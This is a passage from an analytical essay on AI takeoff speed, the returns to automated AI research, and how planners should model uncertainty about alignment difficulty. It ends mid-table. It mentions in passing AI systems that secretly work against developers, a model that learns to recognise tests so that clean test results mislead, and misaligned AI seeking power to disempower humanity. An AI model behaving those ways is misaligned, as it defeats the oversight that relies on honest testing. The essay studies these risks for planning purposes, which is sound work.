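At the low end, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, and the ninth doubling takes about 21 months. At the high end, the same improvement takes less than nine months. The ordinary statistical error in a single estimate thus covers both a takeoff that leaves time to pass laws and one that might end before a legislature had debated them. A later section explains why the long tail this uncertainty produces matters for planning.

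The other subfields do not settle the matter. For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The remaining interval, 0.38 to 2.71, is the widest and includes 1. Language models are the closest match to today's leading systems, but there are reasons to doubt that even their estimate would hold after full automation.

Computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover. Some software improvements only help in very large training runs, so the estimates may credit software with gains that depended on more chips. If so, *r* would be lower in a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips than the historical estimates. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downward. Ho and Whitfill use a crude measure of effort, the number of people who have published papers in a field, which misses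 contributions from neighbouring fields.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is also somewhat doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that the standard version of the model keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Lowering λ does not necessarily lower *r*, since the same historical data would then imply a lower β. But takeoff speed can change even if *r* stays the same. With λ at 1 and *r* still at 1.386, β would be about 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months instead of 17.

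### Separating efficiency from capability

The growth law treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Tadepalli's preprint instead divides software improvement into gains in efficiency and gains in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

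In Tadepalli's model, an explosion driven by software alone requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but developers have to spread the same computing power over all of them, and research stops growing fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

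Each condition has its own returns ratio, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45, well above 1. It depends mainly on how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer tasks and on how much research work consists of long tasks.

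To test how robust these results are, Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each of the model's six uncertain inputs, checks whether both ratios exceed 1, and repeats the process 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49 percent |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37 percent |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7 percent |
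| Neither does | 7 percent |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which comes from a period when people still did most of the research. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it had the lower ratio in 80 percent of draws.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its exact value would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. The growth of research staff accounts for another 11 percent, and none of the other four inputs accounts for more than 2 percent. The rest comes from combinations of inputs. Published evidence on efficiency progress is thin. Tadepalli's main source infers it from the falling prices of a small set of open models over a short period. In the simulation,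 it ranges from a 1.5-fold to a 7.5-fold improvement per year. Leading companies could presumably measure it much better from their own records.

Tadepalli's numbers also suggest a slower start than those of Chan and colleagues. Improving 2.5-fold a year means doubling about every nine months, rather than every four and a half. If the growth law starts at that pace, with *r* at 1.07 and β at 1.01, progress takes about 14 years to become ten times faster. This is only an illustration, because it leaves out Tadepalli's condition on capability. But we can infer little about speed from *r* being above 1, since both central estimates are above 1 and one leads to a tenfold acceleration in under a year and a half while the other takes more than a decade. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that an explosion in the whole economy might take many decades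 to become visible if it only just passes the threshold.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to research. The growth law omits this delay, assuming that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and argues that models of takeoff have neglected it.

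Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If every generation takes three months, for example, only six fit into eighteen months, and six finite improvements, however large, cannot make capability infinite. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, the times (3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on) add up to 6 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into half a year. When the sum is finite, even small improvements per generation are enough, provided they add up without limit.

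He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink this far. New chipmaking technology takes decades to develop, and a better method for the main phase of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model good at research, and the gains from improving them alone would soon run out.

Ord therefore expects a different sequence from the growth law. Progress starts as a steady exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations become shorter and growth accelerates. When generations cannot get any shorter, growth could settle into a new steady exponential, much faster than the first. Finally, progress flattens as the technology approaches a ceiling, which might be the limit of intelligence itself or something much lower, such as the limit of current chips,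 training methods or data.

Takeoff could still be fast. Li and colleagues confirm in a preprint that adding any fixed delay to the growth law prevents capability from becoming infinite, but growth is still faster than exponential if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings would itself double about every six months in the long run. Ord's result removes an infinity that few people believed in and leaves developers to investigate how short a generation can get. Policy can also change the generation time, and Amodei's suggested waiting period for new models would lengthen it directly.

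### The case for a slow takeoff

People who expect a slow takeoff usually argue that research needs things AI cannot multiply by copying itself. For example, a research project might spend a fifth of its time running experiments on a fixed number of chips. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a fifth as long as before, so adding more AI researchers could never make it more than five times faster.

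Computing power is the most direct form of this bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The counterargument is that researchers can already learn much about large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at it. It is unknown whether this would work for the most important discoveries, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The computing bottleneck seems to be the strongest objection to a fast takeoff driven by software, and only experiments at AI companies are likely to settle whether it holds.

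A related objection is that adding more AI workers helps less and less, because progress depends on the tasks that only people can do. World Commerce Review calls this "endogenous dampening" and replies that it need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives the formal argument. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Together, these two feedback loops can outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

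The reply shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but there is little evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate. Tadepalli's simulation provides some evidence, since capability improved fast enough in 85 percent of draws. However, it measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, and it assumes that an AI able to do long tasks can also do all shorter ones. A research director may need only ten minutes to choose between two projects, but that could still be among the last decisions AI learns to make well.

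Some of the work also takes a fixed amount of time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, though developers can partly avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Data could also be a limit, because after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research also gives fairly quick feedback, but biology often doesn't, so progress in biology could be much slower than in AI itself.

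Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, develops this last point into a general argument against fast takeoff. Intelligence helps a scientist choose which hypothesis to test, but a cell culture grows no faster for a genius. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *b* and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *p* of all hypotheses are productive, the chance that a test succeeds is:

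*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*

A perfect agent has *b* = 1 and succeeds in every test. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a mediocre agent with *b* = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent of tests, so the perfect agent is about five times as fast. Even if productive hypotheses become much rarer, the perfect agent is never more than ten times as fast as the mediocre one. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when each test took 1 unit, and 902 units when each test took 100.

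The ceiling of ten comes from setting the mediocre agent's *b* at 0.1, so comparing the perfect agent with a worse one would raise the ceiling. The model also assumes that every agent needs the same time for a test, but a better scientist might design a quicker experiment, learn more from each result or run a thousand tests in parallel.

Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, so his argument applies less to how quickly AI overtakes human researchers than to what happens afterwards. Chan and colleagues agree that even AI far more capable than people might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. New medicines and factories could arrive slowly even after a fast takeoff in AI capability. But Luuk does not dispute that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge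 and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, which would not require a laboratory.

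## Whether there is a fixed quantity to be uncertain about

Takeoff speed depends partly on what AI companies decide, since a company that pauses its research makes takeoff last longer. The difficulty of alignment likewise depends on which kind of AI system developers choose to build. A planner who puts a probability distribution on either quantity may be treating it as fixed when it depends on decisions people haven't made yet.

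The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of the hidden-parameter view in a series of essays on solving the alignment problem. He separates the problem profile, which he takes to be set by nature, from the competence profile, which is how well civilisation responds. The problem profile includes facts such as which training methods produce AI systems that secretly work against their developers, and how much performance developers lose if they keep an AI system's reasoning readable to people. The chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over all possible problem profiles:

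P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

People's actions can change the second factor in each term but not the first. For this to work as a planning model, four premises have to hold:

- There is a fact about how difficult alignment is and how fast takeoff would be.
- The choices of developers and governments do not change that fact.
- One number, or a few, can describe it well enough for planning.
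- Evidence about it arrives while people can still act.

All four are doubtful if "difficulty" and "speed" have their everyday meanings. More careful definitions can make most of them defensible, though usually with some drawback.

### Difficulty needs a target

How hard alignment is depends on the system's capability and design. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that Constitutional AI might be enough to align a plain language model but fail on an equally capable agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving a goal. In the mid-2010s, such agents seemed the most promising route to very capable AI, so a planner estimating alignment difficulty then would probably have had them in mind rather than language models. The amount of alignment work left for people also depends on how much AI systems do.

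A planner can add the missing details to the definition of alignment difficulty. For example, a company might ask how much work it would take to align an agent that can run a research team, assuming that the agent is built like today's language models and that AI systems do half of the alignment research. That question could have a definite answer, but it would not apply to another design. A planner who doesn't know which design developers will use therefore also needs a probability distribution over designs.

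Kaarel Hänni makes a deeper objection in *alignment is infinite*. He describes the big alignment problem as making things go well forever as people, or their successors, become better at thinking. He argues that new ways of thinking keep bringing new challenges, and that nobody can write down a method for all of them in advance, because understanding a way of thinking usually requires using it. He finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 foreseeing the internet and understanding it well enough to manage it. If he is right, there is no total amount of alignment work to put a distribution over.

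However, a plan does not need the total. Hänni himself writes that making the next system that is smarter than we are, and fine to make, is "totally a finite problem". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith also plans only up to the point where people have safe access to the benefits of some minimal form of superintelligence. Even if the series of problems is endless, each step can take a definite amount of work, just as a bank can budget for computer security each year. A planner could treat the work needed for each further gain in capability as the hidden parameter.

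Hänni's concession is limited comfort for AI companies. One of his examples of a smarter system that is fine to make is humanity a year from now, after people have learned more. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to build a separate AI smarter than people any time soon. The problem he calls finite is therefore easier than the one the companies are working on, and a planner's estimate of difficulty may depend heavily on where they decide to stop.

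### Takeoff speed under a reference policy

Developers can change how long takeoff lasts. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months if the leading company uses half of its computing power for capability research, and 22.1 months if it uses a quarter. Someone who forecasts 22 months may think that AI research is harder than Gan assumes, or may expect companies to use less of their computing power for capability research.

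Gan avoids this ambiguity with a reference policy he calls "full speed." Under this policy, the company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers throughout. The hidden parameter is how long takeoff would last under full speed. The model treats any other policy as an action and calculates its effect.

The calculation works by adding up research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. If takeoff lasts *T*₀ months at full speed, the total amount of research it requires, in suitable units, is:

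*z* = 2^(*T*₀/12) − 1

For an 18-month takeoff, *z* is 1.83. A company that halves its research share works at 0.71 times the reference pace, so it finishes when 0.71 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83, at *T* = 22.1 months. A company that does no capability research for the first year and then returns to its usual share has done 2^(*T*/12) − 2 by month *T*, so it finishes after 23.2 months. The table applies the same formula to a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed.

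| Policy | If full speed takes 18 months | If full speed takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 36 |
| Half the research share | 22.1 (4.1 later) | 41.4 (5.4 later) |
| No capability research in the first year | 23.2 (5.2 later) | 38.0 (2.0 later) |

The outcome depends on both the hidden parameter and what the company chooses to do. A year's pause delays the end of takeoff by much less than a year because the company restarts with four times as much computing power. Milestones just after the pause still arrive almost a year late.

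The reference policy has to be specific enough for two people to calculate the same thing from it. "If nobody slows down" is too vague, because it leaves open how many chips companies buy and how many they reserve for customers. Gan's version is specific, but it assumes that the supply of computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does. He defends this assumption by pointing out that one leading AI company buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments. If a pause made investors order fewer chips, it would delay takeoff by more than the table shows.

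### Parameters that change

Some actions, such as safety research, can change the danger itself by making a dangerous technology safe. The preprint *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) first models a technology that is either good or bad from the start. A firm learns which by scaling the technology up or by waiting. The paper then considers a version in which a bad technology can turn good, at a rate that may fall as the technology grows because harms are harder to mitigate at a large scale. In this version, waiting gives people time both to learn about the risks and to reduce them.

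Even with the same evidence, a planner's beliefs can depend on whether they treat the unknown quantity as fixed or changing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a year passes without any informative signal. If the danger is fixed, the probability stays at 50 percent. If a dangerous technology has a 5 percent chance of becoming safe each month, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.95¹², or 27 percent. That drop comes entirely from the assumption that somebody is fixing the problem, which needs its own evidence. Old evidence is also less valuable if the danger can change, because a test that found a fault last year may no longer describe the technology.

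Koh and Sanguanmoo let the technology change only for the better, but a new design or training method could also make alignment harder.

Even a model whose state changes has something fixed in it, such as the rule for how quickly a dangerous state becomes a safe one. In Gan's model, the hazard changes every month as safety knowledge accumulates, but the productivity of safety research is constant. Planners can choose which quantity to treat as the parameter, and it makes sense to choose one that will stay roughly the same between collecting evidence and acting on it.

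### Describing difficulty with a few numbers

Carlsmith accepts that problem profiles have many dimensions and uses a single scale of hardness only for simplicity. He notes that this has a drawback, because a strategy such as concentrating on interpretability may work much better against one profile than against another. A planner can't tell from a single hardness score which of the two profiles they face.

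Difficulty may also vary with capability. A modeller can allow for this by replacing the single number with a function that has a few unknown coefficients. Gan writes the safety knowledge gained from a month of research, at the usual share of computing power, as:

σ(*F*) = *a* × σ̄(*F*)

*F* is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The profile σ̄(*F*) describes how opportunities for safety research vary with capability. Gan assumes the regulator knows this profile and that only the productivity *a* is unknown. This makes learning easy, because a regulator who measured *a* at the start of takeoff would know how productive safety research would be at every later stage.

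But many people who think alignment is hard are worried about the profile. They expect methods that work on weak systems to stop working on strong ones. A modeller could represent this worry with a second unknown coefficient, *b*:

σ(*F*) = *a* × *e*^(−*bF*)

If *b* is 0, as in Gan's numerical scenario, safety research is as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start, but if *b* is 2.3, it is only a tenth as productive by the end. At the start, where *F* is 0, both cases give *a*, so no measurement made then can tell them apart. Two numbers describe the disagreement better than one, but current models provide evidence only about *a*.

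Modellers also have to say what stays fixed when a coefficient changes. Gan does this in two ways. In one, he keeps the danger of unprotected models fixed, so lower productivity makes a full-speed takeoff more likely to end in catastrophe. In the other, he adjusts the danger so that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is always 75 percent. Lower productivity then means only that safety research will help less, not that carrying on as usual is more dangerous. A planner who confused the two could count the effect of low productivity twice.

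The returns to research, *r*, may not stay constant either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour and computing power can weaken the effect of better AI on further progress, so even if *r* is above 1 at the start of takeoff, it might not stay there.

### Two models of the same data

Estimates can also differ because people use different models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If it is above 1, a large AI workforce could keep research accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research,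 and a software-driven intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Two models fitted to the same 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek gave different elasticities. The first, which treats computing power itself as an input to research, gave 2.58. The second, which instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the rapid growth of the largest models made large experiments more expensive.

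Either result would look convincing by itself. With the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is above 1.26 for the first result and below 0.74 for the second. The two estimates average 1.24, which is outside both ranges, so a planner who used the average would be relying on a value that neither model supports.

It is better to treat the choice of model as another unknown. The planner gives each model *M* a probability and calculates:

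P(explosion) = Σ P(*M*) × P(explosion | *M*)

Suppose the planner gives each model a probability of 0.5 and puts the chance of an explosion at 60 percent under the first and 5 percent under the second. The overall chance is 32.5 percent. If new evidence raised the first model's probability to 0.8, the chance would rise to 49 percent.

Whitfill and Wu's own data provide a little evidence of this kind. If the first model were right, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed its estimate, but it did. This counts in favour of the second model, but that model depends on how many large experiments companies could run, and the data on that are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They conclude that it is not obvious which model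 is correct.

Weighting models also doesn't account for possibilities that all of them leave out. Tadepalli's model, for example, deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments, so none of its simulated takeoffs could have stalled for that reason. A planner can reserve some probability for models nobody has written yet, but can't calculate what those models would predict.

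### Evidence that comes too late

The best evidence about alignment difficulty may come only from systems that are already dangerous. This is the case at the top of Martin's scale, where progress on aligning weak systems can be an illusion. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, new information can similarly change the meaning of signals that arrived when the technology was smaller. For example, a long record of clean tests would be less reassuring if a later model turned out to have learned to recognise tests.

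The hidden-parameter model can represent this situation as a signal that carries no information, like a sound in the tiger puzzle when hearing is no better than chance. The planner can still choose the best action under the prior, but any plan that depends on waiting to learn more fails. The premise about timely evidence is therefore needed to learn about difficulty, but not to make decisions while uncertain about it.

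### The comparison with climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have spent decades estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity, a quantity with some of the same problems. It is how much the average surface temperature eventually rises if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. According to *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, a 2020 assessment gave a central estimate of 3.1°C and a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C.

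People choose how much carbon dioxide to emit, but sensitivity is the response to a stated increase, a doubling, so it does not depend on what they choose. The doubling has the same role as Gan's full-speed policy. Sensitivity is not quite constant. *Lessons on Climate Sensitivity From Past Climate Changes* reports that it may have been 30 to 40 percent lower in full glacial conditions than in intermediate ones. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* explains that past climates are harder to use as evidence because the feedbacks that determine sensitivity vary with the climate. Scientists try to correct for the differences, and the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, still provides some of the best evidence against very high values. A quantity can therefore be useful for planning even if it varies and people still debate its definition.

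The comparison with climate sensitivity is weaker where AI planners most need help. Climate scientists can study past warm and cold periods, but there has never been a takeoff. Climate scientists also agree on a unit, whereas measures of alignment difficulty can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. And AI developers keep redesigning the systems that alignment researchers study. *State-dependence of climate sensitivity* (2016) describes regimes within which sensitivity is well constrained, but finds that it is poorly constrained while the climate switches between them. Takeoff looks more like a switch between regimes than a stable regime, so estimates made before it starts deserve less trust than the climate example might suggest.

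### When the model is sound

The hidden-parameter model is sound if the definition of the quantity includes the capability, the design and the reference policy, so that two people who knew all the relevant facts would get the same value. The quantity, or the rule for how it changes, also has to stay the same for as long as the plan relies on it. If two plausible models lead to different actions, the planner has to keep both and give each a probability.

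To check whether a few numbers are enough, a planner can look for two situations with the same values that call for different actions. Costly training and the unverifiable fix could both count as moderately hard on some combined scale, but the first calls for money and time, and the second for research into better tests. A planner choosing between those two kinds of spending needs at least two numbers for difficulty. One number may be enough for a planner who is only choosing how long to delay a model, if both situations would justify the same delay.

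Takeoff speed meets these conditions better than alignment difficulty, because it has a natural unit and Gan's method separates it clearly from people's choices. The main problem is that takeoff models give different results. Alignment difficulty meets the conditions reasonably well for the next generation of AI models, if developers keep roughly the same design. For systems far more capable than people, whose design nobody knows, "difficulty" covers several unknowns, and a distribution over a single number would make them look better understood than they are.

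## Why a distribution can give different advice from a best guess

Comparing a best guess of alignment difficulty with a best guess of takeoff speed can mislead a planner about whether to delay, even if both guesses are reasonable. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

A company has to finish *D* months of safety work to keep control of its AI systems, and takeoff leaves it *T* months to do so. The planner doesn't know either number, but thinks each has three possible values:

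| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D*, months of safety work needed | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| *T*, months that takeoff leaves | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The company succeeds if *D* is at most *T*. It can delay takeoff by 12 months and keep doing safety work at the usual pace, which adds 12 to *T*. For now, *D* and *T* are independent, so the planner would learn nothing about one by finding out the other.

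The medians are 12 months for *D* and 18 for *T*. A planner who treated these as the true values would expect the company to finish with six months to spare, and would conclude that success was certain and that delay would not help.

A planner who uses the distributions has to consider all nine combinations. The table below shows how many months the company has left over in each one, with the probability of that combination in brackets. A minus sign means the company runs out of time.

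| | *T* = 6 | *T* = 18 | *T* = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 3 | 3 (0.09) | 15 (0.12) | 45 (0.09) |
| *D* = 12 | −6 (0.12) | 6 (0.16) | 36 (0.12) |
| *D* = 60 | −54 (0.09) | −42 (0.12) | −12 (0.09) |

The two medians occur together with a probability of only 0.16. The company succeeds in five combinations, with a total probability of 0.58. A 12-month delay would also let it succeed in the two combinations where it is short by 12 months or less. These have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.09, so the chance of success would rise to 0.79. The planner should now delay if a 21-percentage-point gain in the chance of success is worth more than having the benefits of AI a year earlier.

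The gain comes in steps because each quantity has only three values. A six-month delay raises the chance of success to 0.70, the next five months add nothing, and the twelfth month adds the remaining 0.09. A smoother distribution would spread the gain more evenly.

Using means instead of medians changes the answer but doesn't improve it. The mean of *D* is 23.7 months and the mean of *T* is 23.4, so a planner who relied on them would predict certain failure. They would also think that a nine-day delay could make success certain, whereas under the full distribution such a delay achieves nothing. Best guesses can therefore make delay look either less or more effective than it is.

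### Why the shape of the distribution matters

The means would be enough if the payoff were proportional to the time left over. The average time left over is 23.4 − 23.7 = −0.3 months whatever the shape of the two distributions, and a 12-month delay raises it to 11.7. In general, the average of an outcome *f* equals the outcome at the average,

E[*f*(*X*)] = *f*(E[*X*]),

for every distribution of *X* only if *f* is a straight line.

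In the example, by contrast, success depends only on whether the company has enough time. Having 45 months to spare is no better than having three, and the company cannot use the surplus from an easy world to make up for the shortage in a hard one. The average margin is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success.

The same effect can occur without a sharp deadline. In Gan's formula, safety knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard by *e*^(−*S*). If *S* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average hazard is 21 percent of what it would be without safety knowledge. A planner who used the average *S* of 2 would calculate 14 percent and underestimate the hazard by about a third.

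### The Fermi paradox

Astronomy has a well-known case of the same mistake. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that our galaxy contains many civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. People often base the expectation on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the conflict comes from using a single guess for each factor.

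Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented case in which the chance that a star gives rise to a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the nine factors at random from these ranges many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of cases.

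The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But a few draws give thousands of civilisations and pull the average up, while the median is only about nine. If the expected number for a given draw is *N*, the chance of an empty galaxy is roughly *e*^(−*N*), which is close to zero for *N* = 100 but 37 percent for *N* = 1. Many draws give an *N* of around 1 or less, and these account for nearly all of the 21 percent chance that the galaxy is empty.

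Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the exercise for the real equation in two ways. In the first, they picked a published estimate of each factor at random and multiplied the picks together. In the second, they used their own distributions, including one for the rate at which life begins that has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

| Source of the distributions | Mean *N* | Median *N* | Probability that *N* is below 1 |
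|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30 percent |
| Judgements of Sandberg and colleagues | 27 million | 0.32 | 52 percent |

In the second version, uncertainty about the origin of life produces most of the effect. Even if every other factor takes the most optimistic value in the literature, this uncertainty alone gives a 41 percent probability that *N* is below 1. The result therefore depends on whether 50 orders of magnitude fairly describes biologists' uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. Two possible links between them, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation, had only a modest effect when tested.

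### The same method applied to AI

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, applies the recombination method to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bates entered the essay in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at roughly 15 percent once advanced AI exists. The essay's model comes from an earlier report by Carlsmith, which treats catastrophe as a series of steps that must all happen. Bates asked about six of them, including whether alignment is hard, whether deployed systems would seek power in harmful ways, and whether they could gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

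Forty-two readers of websites that discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Bates then picked one answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. A single answer of 1 percent keeps the product at or below 1 percent, because no other answer can exceed 100 percent.

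Bates's headline estimate was a risk of about 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the average answers. Most of this more than tenfold difference comes from the choice of average rather than from accounting for uncertainty. Bates summarised the simulations with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives great weight to very small probabilities. For example, if a fair coin decides whether the risk is one in a million or one in two, the chance of catastrophe is about 25 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1 percent.

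The ordinary average of Bates's simulated risks is 9.6 percent. Even the fall from 18.7 to 9.6 percent comes from a change in averaging method rather than from uncertainty. The 18.7 percent came from averaging the answers to each question on the odds scale. With independent draws, multiplying the ordinary averages gives the same result as averaging the simulated products, apart from random error, just as the expected number of civilisations stayed at 100.

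Mixing different people's answers also assumes that each person's opinions on the six steps are unrelated. Suppose one expert gives every step a probability of 20 percent and another gives every step 90 percent. The first expert's overall risk is close to zero and the second's is 53 percent, so weighting them equally gives 27 percent. Picking an expert at random for each step instead gives an average of 55 percent per step, or 2.8 percent for all six. In the mixed chains, each expert is right about some steps, even though all six of an expert's answers may have one underlying reason, such as a belief about how well safety methods work on stronger systems.

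This seems to have mattered in the survey. In reply to a reader's question, Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, and the average risk was 17.3 percent instead of 9.6 percent. The headline figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7 percent when Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

The direction of the result also depends on the form of the model. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, one low probability makes the world look safe, but the same procedure makes it look dangerous if safety needs six things to go right. Bates acknowledged that the essay examined uncertainty about the model's numbers but hardly any about its structure.

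The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project builds on a 2019 analysis by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and maps in more detail how the steps between today and a possible catastrophe depend on one another. Such a map can show where two inputs share a cause, so that a modeller doesn't sample them independently, but people still have to supply the probabilities.

The bimodal distribution is more useful for planning than the 1.6 percent figure. Bates recommends preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, instead of a single strategy for a medium risk that may not exist. This advice would be sound if the spread of simulated risks described ways the world might be. But the spread in the survey describes how much 42 people disagree, after a procedure that broke up their views. We should therefore have little confidence in the shares of low-risk and high-risk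 worlds.

### When only the average matters

A common objection to distributions over probabilities is that they make no difference to a decision. Suppose a government can pay 5 units for a safeguard that removes the risk of a catastrophe costing 100. In one case, it is sure that the risk is 10 percent. In another, it thinks the risk is 1 percent with probability 0.9 and 91 percent with probability 0.1. The average is again 10 percent:

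0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

The expected loss without the safeguard is 10 units in both cases, so the government should pay. The objection is correct for a single yes-or-no decision made before anything more can be learned, because expected loss is linear in the probability of catastrophe and so depends only on the average probability.

The planner still can't start from the average. In the example with *D* and *T*, the planner has to use the distributions to calculate the probability of success with and without a delay. Consider a second planner who is sure that takeoff leaves 18 months and thinks that alignment needs either 12 months, with probability 0.58, or 60. This planner also gives success a probability of 0.58 but, unlike the first, sees no value in a 12-month delay, because the resulting 30 months would still be too few if alignment needs 60.

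The objection also fails if the government can learn something before deciding. If it could find out for free which risk it faces, it would skip the safeguard in the low-risk case, with an expected loss of 1, and pay 5 in the high-risk case. The average cost would be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

This is 3.6 units less than always paying. A government that is sure the risk is 10 percent would gain nothing from research, so two distributions with the same average can justify different amounts of it. Bates reached a similar conclusion, and found that the most useful difference between low-risk and high-risk simulations was whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity.

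A third exception arises when the same unknown affects several steps. Suppose a company releases five models in turn, and each has the same chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is known to be 10 percent, the company gets through all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If it is 1 percent with probability 0.9 and 91 percent with probability 0.1, the company gets through with probability:

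0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.09⁵ = 0.86

Both cases have the same average risk for a single model. The second is safer over five models because the risk is concentrated in one kind of world, where the first model is likely to cause a catastrophe and the other four can add little risk. If each model's risk were instead drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would fall back to 59 percent. Alignment difficulty is likely to affect several generations of models, so a planner who multiplies average risks could get the total risk badly wrong.

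### The charge of false precision

Critics of numerical forecasts may ask what justifies a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 or 0.4. Sandberg and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a single guess is a stronger claim than any distribution, because it implies complete certainty. This makes a distribution better than a best guess, but even a very wide distribution can rest on arbitrary numbers and lead to precise-looking results, such as a 58 percent chance of success.

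One practical response is to change the inputs and see whether the advice changes. The table does this for the invented example.

| Assumption changed | Success without delay | Success with 12-month delay | Gain |
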